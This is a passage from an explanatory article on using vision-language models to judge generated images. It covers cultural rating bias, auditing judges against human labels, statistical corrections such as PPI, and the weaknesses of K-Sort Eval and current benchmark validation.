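The six VLMs that Lee and colleagues tested tended to give ratings in the middle and upper part of the scale. Three were from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL Flash). Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even for the 213 pictures that the American participants rated 2 or less on average, the models gave a 1 or a 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

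These are the models' average errors in points, compared with each group:

| Pictures | Error against Americans | Error against Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Overall, the judges' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese annotators, but this may be weak evidence of a cultural bias, because a judge that avoids low ratings will be closer to whichever group is more generous. Each group was more generous towards pictures from its own culture. The largest errors came from pictures of Chinese food and clothing that the Americans rated very low.

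Lee and colleagues argue that some cultural preference remains after correcting for the models' avoidance of low ratings. When they told the models to answer as an American would, five of the six still rated the Chinese pictures closer to the Chinese average. However, the instruction raised the share of low ratings on pictures Americans disliked to only 22–27%. The models were still avoiding the bottom of the scale, which could also explain the remaining preference.

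The developer's country made little difference. American models' errors leaned towards the Chinese group by about 0.1 points less than the other models' errors, and on the Chinese pictures all six models were closer to the Chinese annotators. A judge from the users' own country therefore still needs to be tested on their preferences.

Ten annotators can't represent two countries, and all of them knew both cultures well, which probably made the groups more alike than ordinary viewers would be. The annotators also rated the scenes, not the quality of the generated images. The problem arises mainly with prompts that leave room for taste, such as "an appetizing lunch" or "an elegant outfit". For these prompts, Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

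## Auditing and correcting a judge

A judge's published accuracy may not carry over to a new task, so a developer can audit the judge by testing it against human labels on the task and images it will be used for. The developer can also use those labels to correct the judge's results.

### The case for auditing each judge

One reason to audit judges is that important decisions depend on them. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 38 image generators on its benchmark, T2I-CoReBench, using a single VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer roughly 13,500 questions about each generator's pictures. A fault in that judge could distort the whole ranking. A judge's faults can also pass into generators trained on its scores.

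Judges' errors are also largely systematic, so using more prompts won't average them out. A majority of nine votes from the same judge was hardly more accurate than one vote, and an irrelevant sticker lowered the ratings given by all five judges in EditJudgeBias.

A developer also can't infer one property of a judge from another. The larger Qwen3-VL models in *TASTE* reversed fewer verdicts than the smaller ones but agreed with designers no more often. Even two measures of agreement can rank judges differently. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of pictures overall and on six attributes, such as anatomy and style. PickScore's overall ratings correlated more strongly with people's than GPT-4o's did (0.498 against 0.461), but GPT-4o had the higher kappa (0.176 against 0.164). The judges also weighed the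 attributes differently from people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings were closely linked to whether the requested objects were present, the only attribute not strongly correlated with people's overall ratings.

A VLM's general rank partly predicts how well it judges images. Newer and larger models usually judge better, so rank is a fair guide when two models are far apart, but it is a poor guide among the leading models. In SalArt-VQA, GPT-5.4 flagged 5% of the pictures that had obvious defects, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 83%.

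Neither a leaderboard position nor a published score can replace testing the judge on the task itself. How thorough the test should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who uses a judge to pick one of eight pictures for a birthday card may not need an audit.

### How judge error distorts a win rate

Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B in a share θ of pairs. When people prefer A, the judge also names A with probability q_A. When people prefer B, the judge names B with probability q_B, and so wrongly names A with probability 1 − q_B. The judge therefore reports a win rate for A of

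p = θ q_A + (1 − θ)(1 − q_B)

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (p + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language models.

Suppose the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs where they prefer A and on 70% where they prefer B, and reports a 55% win rate for A. The corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1), or 50%, so A's lead comes entirely from the judge's errors. For example, if people prefer A in 50 of 100 pairs and B in the other 50, the judge would pick A in 40 of the first 50 and 15 of the second, for a total of 55.

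The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. It is 75% in this example and would still be 75% if the two rates were swapped, but the judge would then report 45% for A. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with accuracy r can misstate a score by up to 1 − r in either direction. For Gemini 3 Pro, which is 74% accurate on text-to-image pairs, that limit is 26 points, reached only if every error favors the same side.

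#### Why both rates must come from the domain of use

Statisticians call the denominator, q_A + q_B − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the example J is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles any error in the reported win rate. Errors in q_A and q_B can also change the result substantially. If q_B were actually 75% on these images, the corrected win rate would be 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5%, and most of A's lead would be real.

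A judge's accuracy varies between kinds of edit and between sets of prompts, so a developer can't safely reuse these rates from a benchmark. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy can differ greatly even between two language models' answers to the same biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one set of rates to both models could make the better one look worse, with a narrow margin of error around the wrong result.

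### Correcting many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the win rate without estimating q_A and q_B. The judge compares all the pairs, people compare a random sample of them, and the sample shows how far off the judge's win rate is:

θ = p + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − Ŷⱼ)

Human labels on some of the image pairs can be used to correct a judge's estimate of how often generator A wins. The corrected win rate is the judge's win rate for A on the unlabeled pairs, minus the amount by which the judge's win rate for A exceeds people's on the labeled pairs. Suppose the judge prefers A in 55% of 2,000 unlabeled pairs. On 200 labeled pairs, it prefers A 110 times (55%), while people prefer A 100 times (50%). The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by 5 percentage points, and the corrected win rate is 50%.

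A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the result depends only on the human labels, and at 1 it is the same as ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For the example, their formulas give these 95% margins of error:

| Method | Win rate for A | Margin (points) |
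|---|---|---|
| 2,000 judge verdicts, uncorrected | 55% | ±2.2 |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Correction with q_A and q_B | 50% | ±12.7 |
| PPI | 50% | ±7.2 |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6.1 |

The uncorrected verdicts have the smallest margin, but their range of 52.8% to 57.2% excludes the true value. The correction with q_A and q_B has the largest margin because it uses only the estimates of those two rates from the labeled pairs, not the human win rate in those pairs. Ordinary PPI does slightly worse than the human labels alone because it gives full weight to a noisy judge. PPI++ lowers that weight to 0.46 and does best.

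#### How many labels a judge can save

The gain from PPI++ is modest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses it as an effective number of human labels:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

N_lab is the number of labeled pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example, ρ² is 0.25, so adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts to the 200 human labels gives as much information as 260 human labels.

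Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. If two generators are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so these thresholds correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 72%. On the deliberately difficult text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro meets only the lower threshold, and GPT-5 meets neither.

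Dorner and colleagues prove that this correlation limits how many labels any unbiased correction can save. They also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The correlation limit carries over directly to images, but the second result doesn't, because an image judge doesn't perform the same task as the generator.

#### High agreement doesn't make correction unnecessary

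In Arawjo's simulations, researchers could find a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even when the judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.81. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias looks statistically convincing when a judge has little random error.

Bias can also hide a real difference. Arawjo simulated a judge that favored long texts and used it to compare two versions of a writing tool. The judge's scores for the two versions differed by only 0.08 points out of 25, although its agreement with people was 0.83. After PPI with 15 human labels per version, the plainer version led by 1.43 points, close to the 1.5 that Arawjo had built into the data.

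#### When the labeled pairs differ from the rest

PPI depends on people labeling a random sample of pairs. If they label only the pairs that look interesting, the judge's bias on those pairs may differ from its bias on the rest. Most versions also assume that earlier results don't influence which pairs come next. Leaderboards that match generators adaptively break this assumption, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to such leaderboards.

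The correction with q_A and q_B has an advantage over PPI when a developer must reuse old labels. If A wins more often in the new pairs than in the old ones, PPI becomes biased, but this correction stays unbiased as long as q_A and q_B haven't changed. However, its margin of error is wide. On text comparisons from Chatbot Arena, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that human labels alone would have given a lower variance than this correction for all seven judges tested. By the paper's formula, when q_A and q_B are equal, the correction can do better than human labels alone only if both are above about 85%.

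### Objections to audits

Judges improve so quickly that an audit may be out of date within months. But human labels don't depend on the judge, so a developer can test a new judge on the same pairs and pay only for the calls. New generators are a bigger problem. The judge's bias towards their pictures is unknown, so each new generator needs some new labels.

Human labels are also noisy and costly. Random labeling errors do limited harm because they only pull a win rate towards 50%, as a judge's random errors do. Systematic errors are worse because the correction makes the judge's result match the annotators' verdicts, including their mistakes.

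The human labels used to audit a judge can themselves be faulty. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers and found that many either had no human evaluation or described it too poorly for others to repeat. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected over 100,000 annotations in four formats and found that a metric could do better in one setting and worse in another. These problems are a reason to check the labels, not to skip the audit, because any claim that a judge is accurate also depends on human labels. An audit of 300 comparisons, at half a minute each, takes one person two and a half hours.

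A harder objection is that a biased judge may still rank generators correctly. Suppose each generator competes against the same opponents and the judge's two rates are the same for all of them. The reported win rate is then

p = Jθ + (1 − q_B)

If J is positive, p rises with θ, so the ranking is right even though the win rates are wrong. This helps explain how the judge behind *GenArena*'s leaderboard could rank generators well despite many wrong verdicts.

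But the argument fails if the judge favors one generator's style. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which were 79% accurate, to grade ten leading language models on exam questions, and the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one. An audit needs to compare the judge's errors across generators. With 290 labeled pairs for each of two generators, the difference between their values of J has a margin of about 14 points, so this check can detect only large differences. Correcting each generator's result using that generator's labeled pairs is safer than assuming the bias cancels out.

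### K-Sort Eval

*K-Sort Eval* (ICLR 2026) tries to avoid collecting new labels by reusing human votes from K-Sort Arena, where people rank four pictures that different generators made for the same prompt. It keeps 500 of these rankings. To rank a new generator, the method has it make a picture for one of the prompts, and GPT-4o then ranks all five pictures, shown in random order.

Because people have already ranked the four old pictures, the method can check how well GPT-4o did on them. It calculates the rank correlation ρ between GPT-4o's order and the human order and turns it into a weight:

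λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−5ρ))

The estimate of the new generator's ability then becomes

μ′ = λ μ₁ + (1 − λ) μ₀

where μ₀ is the estimate before GPT-4o's ranking and μ₁ is what it would be if the ranking were fully reliable. Perfect agreement on the old pictures gives a weight of 0.99, and a complete reversal gives 0.01. A ranking with no correlation to the human one still gets a weight of 0.5.

The method also saves calls by choosing informative comparisons. It compares the new generator with old ones that are close to it in estimated ability but different from one another, and it stops when the standard deviation of the estimate falls below 0.75.

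#### Results

In a test on five image generators ranked between 5th and 29th on the human leaderboard, the method reproduced every rank and came within 0.1 points of every original score. In 91% of runs on images, it needed fewer than 90 images. For FLUX.1-dev it needed 81, compared with 500 in the whole collection. FLUX.1-dev came third instead of fifth without the weighting, and ninth when the instruction lacked detailed judging criteria.

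These results probably overstate how well the method would place an unknown generator. The researchers tuned its settings on FLUX.1-dev, one of the five test cases. They also discarded human votes that conflicted with the overall leaderboard, then measured success by agreement with that leaderboard. The scores match more closely than their standard deviations of about 0.7 would suggest.

The published formula for the uncertainty also appears to be wrong. It gives the variance of the new estimate as λ²v₁ + (1 − λ)²v₀, where v₀ and v₁ are the variances that go with μ₀ and μ₁. That is the variance of a weighted sum of two independent quantities, but the method defines a mixture of two distributions, whose variance is at least λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₀. With a weight of 0.5, the published formula cuts the variance by at least half, even though GPT-4o's ranking had no correlation with people's. This should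 make the method stop sooner, yet it needed more pictures with the weighting (81) than without it (70), so the code may differ from the formula.

A deeper limitation is that the weight depends only on the old pictures. If GPT-4o ranks these as people did but overrates the new generator's style, the method still gives its judgment almost full weight. PPI would detect this bias because people would label some of the new generator's pictures. K-Sort Eval skips that step, which saves human labeling but leaves it unable to measure the judge's bias on the new generator's pictures.

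### An audit in order

Suppose a developer wants to use a judge to compare two generators. The sample sizes below come from the usual formula for a 95% margin e around a share a:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / e²

1. Define the use. A leaderboard calls for pairs from different generators, while best-of-N selection calls for pairs from the same one. Record the judge's exact version, instruction and settings, and decide how small a difference matters.
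2. Tune the judge on separate pairs. Twenty labeled pairs were enough for Slyman and colleagues to choose a good phrasing out of ten. Don't use these pairs again. Arawjo warns that even looking at a few disagreements and adjusting the instruction makes the judge seem better on those pairs than it is.
3. Measure agreement on randomly chosen pairs. If accuracy is about 75%, a margin of 5 points takes about 290 pairs, and a margin of 3 points takes 800. Have several people label some of the same pairs to see how far they agree.
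4. Test stability. This needs no labels. Run each pair once as it is, once more unchanged and once with the images swapped, then repeat with a reworded instruction. Measuring a reversal rate of 20% to within 4 points takes about 385 pairs.
5. Test error detection. Plant errors in some correct pictures, make harmless changes to others, and have people confirm both. With hit and false alarm rates of 65% and 55%, measuring the gap to within 10 points takes about 180 pictures of each kind, and to within 5 points about 730.
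6. Test rare but serious failures separately. If the judge catches all of 300 unsafe pictures, its true miss rate is probably below 1%. After only 30 pictures, it could still be as high as 10%.
7. Correct the final result with PPI++ and report the margin, the effective number of labels, how the pairs were sampled and who labeled them.
8. Repeat whatever a change affects. A new judge needs a new run on the old pairs, and a new generator needs new labels.

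The pairs from step 3 can also be used for the correction in step 7 if they are a random sample of the pairs in the comparison. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per generator and sets 15 as the minimum. Thirty labels are too few to measure accuracy well, since the margin of error at 75% accuracy is about plus or minus 15 points.

A good judge reduces the number of labels needed for the final win rate. These are approximate numbers for two evenly matched generators, assuming that the judge errs equally often in both directions and compares a very large number of pairs:

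| Judge's accuracy | ρ² | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 380 | 1,070 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 290 | 800 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 250 | 680 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 200 | 540 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 140 | 380 |

Even a judge with 90% accuracy therefore doesn't make human labels unnecessary. It cuts their number by almost two thirds.

### How current benchmarks validate their judges

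Image benchmarks usually carry out only part of such an audit. T2I-CoReBench gives each prompt a list of yes-or-no questions that people have checked, and a correct picture gets "yes" on all of them. Li and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for its agreement with people and its efficiency. The benchmark measures agreement by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (q₁ + q₀) / 2

where q₁ is the share of satisfied requirements that the judge accepts and q₀ is the share of unsatisfied ones that it rejects. A judge that always answers "yes" therefore scores only 50%, a safeguard that GenExam's share of matching answers lacks.

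Balanced accuracy still doesn't show which way a judge errs. A judge with a q₁ of 90% and a q₀ of 60% has a balanced accuracy of 75%, and so does one with the two rates reversed. If a generator meets half its requirements, the first judge would score it at 65% and the second at 35%. Readers could correct such scores if benchmarks published both rates, ideally for each generator.

Some studies check a judge only against another judge. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B compare 3D models generated from a single photograph. The judges saw each 3D model from 24 angles. About 26% of verdicts changed when the two candidates swapped places, and the researchers discarded these. On 120 of the remaining pairs, the judges agreed 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66.

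The researchers call the protocol reliable, but they didn't compare its verdicts with people's. If the two judges were equally accurate and made independent errors, 83% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 91%. If they made the same errors, their agreement would imply almost nothing about their accuracy. Both models have scored close to chance on other tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text-to-image pairs and InternVL3-8B on edited photographs.

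High agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are right, as one group of pairs in the study illustrates. Each pair had an intact 3D model and a copy with parts of its surface removed. For models from one generator, Stable Fast 3D, the judge preferred the intact version only 40% of the time, which is compatible with guessing, yet the two judges agreed on 82% of these pairs. The damage may have been almost invisible at the resolution used, in which case neither version should have been preferred. Human labels could have shown whether people saw a difference that both judges missed.
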